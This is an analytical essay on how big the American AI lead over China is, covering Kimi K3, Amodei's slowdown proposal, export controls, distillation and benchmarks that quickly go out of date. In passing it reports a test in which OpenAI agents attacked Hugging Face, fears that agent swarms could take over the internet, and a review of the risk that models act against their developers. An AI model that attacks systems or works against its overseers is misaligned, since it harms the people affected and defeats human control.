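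The two gaps also matter for different reasons. The lag of open models determines how soon anyone in the world can download a dangerous capability, while China's lag matters more for the balance of power between governments. If an American company published the weights of its best model, the open-model gap would close immediately, but China's lag would stay the same, at least at first.

### Who cited which figure

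Three fellows commented on V4 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, and two of them, Chris McGuire and Jessica Brandt, put the American lead at about seven months. McGuire argued that V4 showed American export controls were working, and that closing their loopholes could extend the lead to years. Brandt wanted sanctions on Chinese companies that distill American models. Neither gave a source for the seven-month figure, but it matches Epoch's average for 2023 to 2025. If they took it from Epoch, they were using a past average as a current measurement.

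McGuire also thought DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months was broadly consistent with seven months. That is a generous reading, and DeepSeek's estimate covered only reasoning. The size of the lead also doesn't show how much export controls contributed to it, which could be nothing or a great deal.

The third fellow, Michael Horowitz, called the performance gap "the wrong question". He thought it mattered more which country's AI was used by people and organizations, and that V4 could be widely adopted because it was cheap and open. On that view, policymakers would not learn very much from a more accurate measurement of the lead.

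Alvin Graylin, who spent decades helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argued against the strategy McGuire supported in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He wrote that the US lead had shrunk from 12–14 months to "roughly two to three months" while Washington was tightening export controls. He concluded that the controls should cover only genuine military threats and threats such as biological and nuclear weapons, and that the two governments should talk about AI safety.

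Graylin did not explain how either lead was measured. The earlier figure is close to Epoch's maximum, but the later one is shorter than any lag in Epoch's data up to 2025. If the two figures come from different measures, some of the apparent narrowing may not be real. He acknowledged that officials might have intelligence that the public does not.

A shrinking lead could also support tighter export controls. In July, as Moonshot was releasing its next major model, Kimi K3, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic wanted stricter controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. McGuire had asked for much the same policy in April, arguing that the gap was not closing. Graylin agreed with Anthropic that the gap was closing but drew the opposite conclusion about the controls.

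In late November Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. A week earlier, the House Homeland Security Committee had called for an American open-weight model because it was concerned that the US lacked a competitive one at a similar price. A longer Chinese lag would not have addressed that concern. Building such a model would narrow the gap between open and closed models, but it would not by itself increase America's lead over China, because Chinese companies could download it too.

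## Kimi K3 and the dispute over slowing down, July to December 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It ranked third that month on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis but had dropped to ninth by mid-September. By then Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed slowing AI development, but by no more than America's lead over China, so judging the proposal required knowing how long that lead was.

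### From third place to ninth

In July, China seemed to have almost caught up. Only two models ranked above K3: Claude Fable 5, released five weeks earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released one week earlier. In Moonshot's own published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

But the list of benchmarks was unbalanced. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) pointed out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, none tested hacking, biology or chemistry, and the few that involved mathematics were not demanding. When Epoch AI tested K3 on very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than an American model that was seven months old.

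The estimated gap depended just as much on the choice of index. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though scaling01 had to work out K3's Epoch score from early results. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, which were among K3's strengths.

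ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), a wire report of September 15, includes K3's fall to ninth place. K3 fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released better models. (A rank does not show how far ahead the other models are, so the fall does not prove that the lead grew much.) The headline still said that China was closing the gap, and the article supported this partly with Stanford's annual report, whose figures came from March.

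### The joint cyber test

Moonshot had published nothing on hacking, but on July 23 the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, released a preliminary joint evaluation. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used two tests. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets, from triggering a flaw to taking control of the machine. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a model has to break into in 32 steps. The same task would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

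The table adds exact percentages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking until K3.

| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws used to gain full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

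K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so real attacks would be harder.

These results are good evidence that K3 was well behind at hacking, but much weaker evidence about its general ability. Even its overall cyber score rested on ExploitBench alone, because of how the evaluators had to run the model. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but customers get the versions that refuse to help with attacks. K3 helped without refusing, so a criminal might have found it more useful than a stronger American model.

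### What distillation explains

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's best answers. The Decoder wrote that this kind of training, called distillation, could explain why K3 was so much better at general tasks than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so anyone who collected Claude's answers in bulk would get many about programming but very few about hacking.

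The theory fits the scores, but so does the simpler explanation that Moonshot concentrated on the kinds of task it later reported results for. Fable had been out for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only late in K3's training. It could have distilled older models for much longer. On September 8 three American security agencies said that Moonshot and other Chinese companies had been extracting answers from American models since at least late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

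How much distillation helps Chinese companies is uncertain. ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which, based on how ability has risen with computing power in the past, suggests a lead of about 13 months. Using the few experiments available, including some by DeepSeek, the institute estimated that distillation cuts that lead by six and a half months. The remaining lead is about the size people observe, which gives the estimate some support. But other advantages of following could account for some of the same reduction. For instance, Chinese labs can buy training material cheaply a few months after American labs have paid full price for it.

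Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, objects to the idea that everything China builds is stolen. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* he says that Chinese models "are not excellent only because of distillation" and that there is real innovation too.

Better evidence may come in 2027. If distillation saves Chinese developers six months and Anthropic's new defenses against it hold, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind that year. Anthropic says the defenses have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Programming is especially hard to protect because much of the work happens on the customer's own computer, where every action the model takes is visible.

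### Amodei's limit on pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

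The plan has three steps: AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones that existed. He wrote that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

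In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei says that if the democracies slow down on their own by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports. He believes such measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

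On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In an excerpt in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he puts the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. By his own rule, that lead is too short for the democracies to safely take the extra year or two he had hoped for in September, except perhaps a single year. For more time, they would need a longer lead or an agreement with China.

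### The replies

President Trump answered the first essay the next day, saying that America was ahead and should stay ahead. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* adds that Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. He said only one thing about the lead, that America was "the most sophisticated country in the world".

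Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more about China but gave no clearer measure of its position. Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race* played a clip in June in which he said China was "trailing substantially". On September 15, after Amodei's essay, he told a House committee that America had a "substantial lead" in advanced chips, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Chips are an input, so the chip remark does not establish how good either country's models are.

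If China was substantially behind, Amodei's rule would have left some room to slow down, but Bessent did not draw that conclusion. He complained to the committee that Chinese companies were stealing from American models by distilling them. In the same hearing, he called for more open American models, which Chinese companies could download.

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." In 2025, when he put the lead at three to six months, he also wanted fewer rules. His main objection to Amodei's essay did not depend on China. He called the essay an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out newer rivals, and said that any company worried about its own models was free to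 slow down.

Chinese state media also attacked the essay. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that a Global Times editorial described the essay's true agenda as holding back Chinese AI. This aim was already public, since Amodei had explicitly asked for export controls. China Daily argued that American restrictions had failed, citing DeepSeek and K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. DeepSeek and K3's developer had both built good, cheap models, but K3 was by then ninth on the index that had made it famous. Another Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quoted experts who thought that both American camps were anxious because China was closing the gap.

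Chinese papers had a reason to make the lead look small, because a small lead makes export controls look useless. China's minister of state security gave a rather different impression that weekend when he named Claude and GPT in a warning that AI could find and exploit software flaws.

None of these remarks contained a measurement of the lead apart from Sacks's estimate. They all concerned a proposal whose size depended on one.

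### Three months or nine

If American labs agreed to work at half speed while Chinese labs carried on as before, the American lead would shrink by half a month every month. A three-month lead would last six months, and a nine-month lead would last eighteen.

Chinese labs might slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. If they dropped to three-quarters of their usual speed, the lead would shrink by only a quarter of a month each month. The speeds are invented, but they show how much depends on the starting figure:

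| Lead at the start | China keeps its usual speed | China drops to three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Level after 6 months | Level after 12 months |
| 9 months | Level after 18 months | Level after 36 months |

In the first case, the American labs delay their own progress by exactly the length of their lead, three or nine months. In the second, they gain twice as much time, six or eighteen months. Amodei gets the year or more he wanted only if the lead is nine months and Chinese progress is slower.

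The same difference could decide the fate of an actual proposal. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help develop its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If America is three months ahead and China doesn't slow down, the law would put China in front. If America is nine months ahead, it would still have a lead of at least four months. (These are middle estimates from a model with a wide range of outcomes.)

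Some delays slow AI development so little that the lead hardly matters. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial" in such a close race, but under Lifland's model it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

Lifland also thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, in which case a lead of either three or nine months is far too short. He would pause research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with Beijing. Trump wants to keep whatever lead the US has. The exact size of the lead therefore matters most to people whose views fall between these two, who would accept a slowdown if they were sure that China would not overtake the US.

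The American lead is usually measured by how long ago American models were at China's present level, but the lead that matters for a slowdown is how long Chinese labs will need to reach the level the Americans have already reached. scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap. By the usual measure, K3 was about five months behind on the Epoch index, but scaling01 expected Chinese models to take until around March 2027 to match Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had announced in April. That is a gap of 11 months. It is a forecast, and Mythos Preview's score was converted from Anthropic's own version of the index, but it suggests that the usual measure can understate how much time is available for a slowdown.

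### Three percent and nine months

Estimates published that autumn seemed to conflict. The 3 percent gap that China Daily reported on October 9 came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. Its analyst Robert Lea had put the gap at 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. The latest fall came after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

Stanford had already reported a gap of 2.7 percent in April, when Bloomberg's figure was still at least three times as high. The two must have been measuring different things, and China Daily's phrase "the lowest on record" can only refer to Bloomberg's own series. Readers can't tell what a gap of 3 percent amounts to in time or in tasks without knowing the scale.

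The same article quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Epoch AI's data do not support the earlier figure, since the longest lag they show since 2023 is 14 months. Using a gap of two to three years as the starting point makes China's progress look much faster than it was.

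In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. It did not name a source for the nine months. The article started from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models had been three to six months behind in September, and gave reasons to expect the gap to grow:

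- Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases because of the new limits on renting chips abroad.
- American companies had improved their defenses against distillation.
- American labs had released much stronger models.

The first two are reasons Chinese labs may progress more slowly in future, so the nine-month figure is best read as a forecast. The only measured lag in the article came from Epoch AI, which put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

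The article reported an 18-point gap between the best American and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index. Part of that gap may come from tests newly added to the index, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Chinese models did somewhat worse on the new tests. That test is a sensible addition, but November's gap is not directly comparable with July's because the index changed.

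Less dramatic estimates of the American labs' lead varied much less. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* put it at six to nine months in November. In December, 80,000 Hours put it at six and a half months and ChinaTalk at six to seven. These estimates are not all independent, since ChinaTalk started from Epoch AI's average, but together they suggest that the lead changed much less between October and November than the two headlines implied.

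People still disagree about which tests to trust. Noahpinion's *China is winning the other tech race* quotes The Economist's finding that America's lead was about four months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The gap between those two figures is almost as large as the gap between the two leads in the example above.

### The "but China" claims

In December Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the British research organization GovAI, argued that better measurements would not settle the matter, because people who oppose regulation by answering "but China" usually have more in mind than test scores. Qian sorts their claims into six groups, three about AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three about its results (commercial success, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy).

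Qian disputes the claim that China's surveillance system and control of the internet give its companies more training data. Qian argues that only about 1.1 percent of the web is in Chinese, that platforms such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting their content, and that Chinese companies have little reason to share their data. Labs in both countries therefore train mostly on the same Western internet.

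Raw text also matters less than it did. According to an estimate that Qian cites, OpenAI and Anthropic used 67 percent of their computing power in early 2024 for pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of general material. By late 2026 that share was expected to be 7 percent, while the share for later training in particular skills had risen from 5 percent to 55 percent. Later training requires specialized exercises, which Chinese labs still buy from others, and a large store of surveillance video is a poor substitute for them.

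According to Qian, claims about what comes out of AI commonly hold that America is best at the frontier and China is good at something else, so a slowdown would take away America's one advantage and leave China with its own. America is ahead in commercial success. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. China is ahead in open-weight models. Kumari cites a count by which Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face in 2025. Chinese models are also well suited to wide use across the economy. Kumari repeats an estimate that they can handle about three-quarters of the engineering tasks on one company's platform at roughly a fifth of the price.

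#### Testing the claim about talent

Qian counters the examples of famous researchers who have returned to China with the study in which 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers stayed in America. Qian adds that DeepSeek has about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.

The study covers only people who had already moved to America by 2019, so it can't show what younger researchers are doing. La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA* reports an analysis by The Economist of who wrote 600 papers from the main AI conference of 2025. For the first time, more of the conference's papers had lead authors based in China than in America or Europe. Nine of the ten universities that produced the most authors were Chinese. SAN reports, citing Stanford, that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to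 America had fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

Qian is right that there has been no mass return to China, but wrong to suggest that talent still simply flows from China to America. Fewer people are moving to America in the first place, and Qian's article, which criticizes selective evidence, leaves this out. Qian is also right that the decline makes little difference to a slowdown lasting months, because students who stay in China today will affect its AI over many years and will still need chips.

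#### Testing the claim about electricity

Electricity is a better test, because China has had an enormous advantage in it for years. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to SAN, while the United States added 54. If electricity were what held AI back, Chinese labs should have been overtaking American ones. Instead, they stayed more than half a year behind and rented American chips abroad when they ran short of computing power.

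Qian's answer holds up in the case of Chinese chips. According to the makers' figures in Tom's Hardware, Huawei's next AI chip will perform about a twenty-fifth as many calculations per second as Nvidia's newest, at the low precision suited to running trained models. Cheap power makes it easier to run many slow chips, but they have to be manufactured first.

The Freedom Frequency points out that if China did get the chips, either by learning to make them or because Washington relented, it would already have the power stations, more researchers and a government intent on using AI throughout industry. That is a good reason to watch Chinese chipmaking closely, but it is not evidence that China could take the lead during a pause of a few months.

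### Reasons to plan for a shorter lead

Public tests cannot measure models that companies have kept private, and the known cases mostly suggest that the American lead is larger than the tests show. ChinaTalk says that American labs often hold back their best models for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out, and would add two months to the American lead for this reason. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. China could still be closer than it looks if its government has a secret model. That is harder to rule out, but the model's developers would have to compete for the same scarce chips.

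A second objection is that comparing frontier models is the wrong way to measure a lead. Webster suggests defining a lead as the set of tasks that people can do with one country's AI but not with the other's. America has such a lead, but so does China, because the best model that people can run on their own machines without the developer's permission is often Chinese. On this view, a slowdown by American labs could let cheap Chinese models become standard around the world. That depends on what the labs hold back. Slower research would not stop American companies from selling the models they already have, though a ban on new releases would hurt them more.

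The third objection is that the measurements, even if accurate, may not hold for long. If AI is starting to speed up AI research, a lab that reaches that stage during an American slowdown could progress much faster than past trends suggest, and a lead of several months might disappear in a few weeks. Since estimates of the lead run from about three months to more than nine, a cautious government might decide to plan for three.

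This is the same insurance reasoning that was behind the high estimates of Soviet missiles, and it works if going too fast does little harm. Amodei and Lifland think going too fast could be catastrophic, so for them planning on a three-month lead is no more cautious than planning on a nine-month one. A government could instead start to slow down and keep testing Chinese models as they appear. Testing K3's hacking skills took a week. But the government would have to decide beforehand how small its lead could get before it sped up again.

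## How quickly evidence about AI goes out of date

Estimates of AI capabilities rarely stay accurate for as long as the forecast of Soviet missile launchers that American intelligence agencies made from Corona satellite photographs in September 1961. That forecast was still accurate almost two years later, because launchers take a long time to build and stay where they are.

If a tester watches a model break into a simulated network, later events cannot change the fact that the model can do it. But the claim that AI can do no more than that goes out of date. Claims that a rival is seven months behind, or that AI is not yet dangerous, go out of date in the same way.

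### How an estimate expires

Evidence about AI most often goes out of date because a new model comes out. On Epoch AI's index, 13 models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven or eight weeks. The top score rose by 14 points a year in that period, compared with 6 a year for models that did not reason before answering. A six-month-old estimate therefore misses about 7 points of progress, up from 3. Progress is uneven, though, and no model that Epoch AI scored between mid-June and mid-August 2026 beat the June record.

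Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench. The leading American models had scored 76.2 percent on ExploitBench only six weeks earlier, when British and American testers used it on Kimi K3, though the settings may have differed. Once the leading models saturate a test, only the models behind them can still improve their scores, so the gap on that test can only shrink, even if the real gap is growing.

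If test questions end up in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Researchers cause some of these leaks. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a review of 255 studies which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items to ChatGPT within a year. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the group behind the ARC-AGI puzzles tries to limit the problem by reporting top scores only on questions it keeps hidden.

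Scores on an index can change even when the models don't, because the index's makers add tests and recalculate. In an Epoch AI table that ends in December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. Among the models in both tables, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one had shrunk from 8.7 points to 6.8, a difference equal to about seven weeks of progress. These revisions are within the margins of error, but they were large enough to change a headline.

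Some published figures change within a day. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI altered five scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after publishing it. One was a rival's FrontierMath score, which went from 87.8 percent to 78 percent and then to 83 percent.

Testers may also discover that they have been using a model badly. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public puzzles of a test called ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored 38.3 percent when the company ran it with two settings from its own products. One setting let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarized the oldest part of a long session instead of deleting it. An agency that tests a rival's model with the wrong settings could underestimate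 it just as badly.

Public estimates also leave out models that companies don't release. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize's *Results* for September therefore include another model from the series, GPT-6.1 Sol, but not Astra. Anyone who judged the most advanced AI by that list was probably underestimating it from the day the list came out.

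### Two tests that AI passed quickly

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher for using fewer moves. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the best models scored below 1 percent, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
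|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | under 1% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the standard scores for November, and the rest come from ARC Prize. In the standard setup, every model gets the same simple interface and must decide for itself which notes to keep. The provider's setup adds features like the two that OpenAI had tried in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that with OpenAI's features but its reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent, far more than it did on the standard setup at full effort.

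TNW admits that it was one of many outlets to compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the standard setup. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that setup, so the fair comparison still shows an eightfold improvement in eight weeks.

The Decoder reported in the summer that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fair way to compare companies, while OpenAI thought tests should match the way people use its models. Both have a point. A common setup is better for ranking models, but a tester who wants to find out what a rival could do with a model, or how dangerous the model might be, should use the best setup available, because the rival will do the same.

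ARC-AGI-3's designers expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more moves than a person. Less than six months after the benchmark launched, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of the levels.

Scores on more practical work have risen quickly too. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were both released in September. Fable 5.2 still fell short on most of the projects, but the top score had roughly doubled in two months.

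### The delay before publication

Much academic research on AI is out of date by the time it is published. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) identified 11,628 medical publications on language models from January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 that named a model the researchers could date, they measured the age of the newest model at publication. The average age rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in spring 2026.

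Randomized trials, the most rigorous studies, were among the most out of date. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with 3 months for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this more to the choice of model than to the length of trials, because 62 percent of the trials tested a family of models that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of families still in development, trials used models about as recent as those in other work. But there were only 22 such trials, and a slow trial could start with a current model and finish with a discontinued one, so the length of trials may explain more of the delay than Bin Tareaf and colleagues allow.

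Gringras and Salahshoor studied 18,574 papers in medicine, law, education, programming and science. They compared the best model tested in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. In the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate the gap, the median was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

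The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers do not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed one six months before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date, the gap was only 3.5 points, or about three months. The delay between testing and publication adds to either figure. They also found no sign that critics of AI deliberately tested weak models, since papers with negative conclusions did not use significantly older models than papers with positive ones. But just over half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and few readers would take that to mean only older models.

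*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined only 40 publications, chosen for variety rather than as a representative sample. When each publication appeared, the newest model in it was a median of 281 days old (395 for journal articles and 56 for preprints). Only three publications had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono notes that some findings age more slowly than others. A new release can overturn a ranking or a claim that AI cannot do something, but a finding about how much students trust AI may hold for much longer.

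None of these studies covered government reports, which can appear much faster. But a legislator who accepts only peer-reviewed evidence will mostly read about models that are at least about a year old.

### Dividing the age by the lead

Small errors matter less when the lead is large, so a sensible test of an old estimate takes both its age and its size into account:

ratio = age of the estimate / lead it reports

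Suppose someone reports a seven-month lead and a politician cites it ten months later. Whenever an estimate is older than the lead it reports, the rival has had more time than it seemed to need to reach the leader's old level. The rival's current models are probably better than the leader's models in the original comparison. The leader's models have also improved, so the lead may still be seven months, but the old estimate is now poor evidence for that.

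The ratio also shows how easily the lead could have disappeared. If the rival progresses twice as fast as the leader, it gains a month every month. To gain seven months in ten, it needs to go 1.7 times as fast. In general, it needs to go 1 + 1/ratio times as fast:

| Use of a seven-month lead | Age when it matters | Ratio | Speed at which the rival would have caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech one month later | 1 month | 0.14 | 8 times the leader's |
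| A speech ten months later | 10 months | 1.4 | 1.7 times |
| A bill that takes 18 months to have effect | 18 months | 2.6 | 1.4 times |
| The same bill, based on an estimate already ten months old | 28 months | 4 | 1.25 times |

A rival could plausibly have progressed 1.4 times as fast as the leader, but probably not eight times as fast. Lawmakers drafting a bill that takes eighteen months to have effect should therefore not build a particular lead into it. They could instead require officials to measure the lead again when the law comes into force, and regularly after that.

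An estimate of a short lead goes out of date sooner than an estimate of a long one. In July, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the American frontier, according to one index. By mid-September, that estimate was already more than a month and a half old, so its age exceeded the lead it measured.

A low ratio doesn't guarantee that an estimate is still current, however, because models improve in jumps. The day before K3 came out, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was about as good as the best American model of seven months earlier. The next day, China was just over four months behind. Before relying on even a recent estimate, one should check whether either side has released a major model since.

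### Errors in both directions

On April 23, 2026, the best American model on the Epoch index was 10.7 points ahead of the best Chinese one. The lead fell to 5.2 points in July, when the Chinese model K3 came out and the American record had hardly moved. Anyone still using the April figures would have thought China was about twice as far behind as it was.

Two months later, K3 had dropped in the rankings, and people who remembered its place in July overestimated China's position. Old evidence was now misleading in the opposite direction, so a reader who knows only that an estimate of a lead is old cannot tell whether to raise or lower it.

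Old estimates of what AI can do are nearly always too low, because today's best model is rarely worse than last year's and testers keep finding better ways to use existing models. The main exceptions are scores that were too high to begin with, for instance because the test questions had leaked.

### The claim that AI is not yet dangerous

The claim that AI is not yet dangerous enough to justify delay also goes out of date. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer.

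In early 2026 there was good evidence that AGI had not arrived. Models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and a few months earlier the best agent had failed 97.5 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But these scores could not prove that AGI was a long way off, because that depended on how fast the scores would rise.

Live Science reported that by September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was suggesting that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time". Brockman was launching a product, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Whether Krishnan was right still depends partly on how one defines AGI, but nobody had proved the idea wrong.

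AI can also be dangerous without being AGI. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July only had to be good at hacking.

A more careful assurance can go out of date in the same way. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR wrote that its best guess was to agree, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

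How long a safety assurance lasts depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because it could not carry out a serious attack, the next model may not be. Safeguards that had worked on a model capable of such an attack would be more reassuring, although testers would still have to check that they worked on its successor. Anthropic's conclusion described its models as of July, and the company had released at least four more by the time METR's review came out. In November it released Fable 5.2, which scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. The July conclusion does not cover these newer models, though this does not show that they are dangerous.

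Evidence about what AI can do goes out of date, which is a particular problem for anyone who cites it to argue that development can safely speed up. If they succeed, AI will improve faster and the evidence will go out of date sooner.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while the evidence keeps changing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts called this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Measures based on early, limited evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but governments that wait for firm evidence may act too late, especially if capabilities improve suddenly.

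Each side of the acceleration debate can cite part of this dilemma. Opponents of regulation can argue that early rules may target the wrong thing, and a rule written around the models of 2023 would probably have aged as badly as the research. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that by the time a danger is well documented, companies may already have released the model that poses it. Whether it is worse to regulate too early or too late depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how easily a government could undo it. A needless delay of a few months is usually easier to recover from than a catastrophe, but a rule that let a hostile government take a lasting lead might not be.

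People who want to speed up AI also have to choose between acting on limited evidence and waiting for proof when they judge a rival. They often argue for acting on limited evidence, because America cannot wait for proof that China is about to overtake it. If they also demand firm proof of danger from AI at home, they need to explain why the standard differs. People who would stop development on early signs of danger, but won't consider a Chinese lead until China has one, need to explain the same thing.

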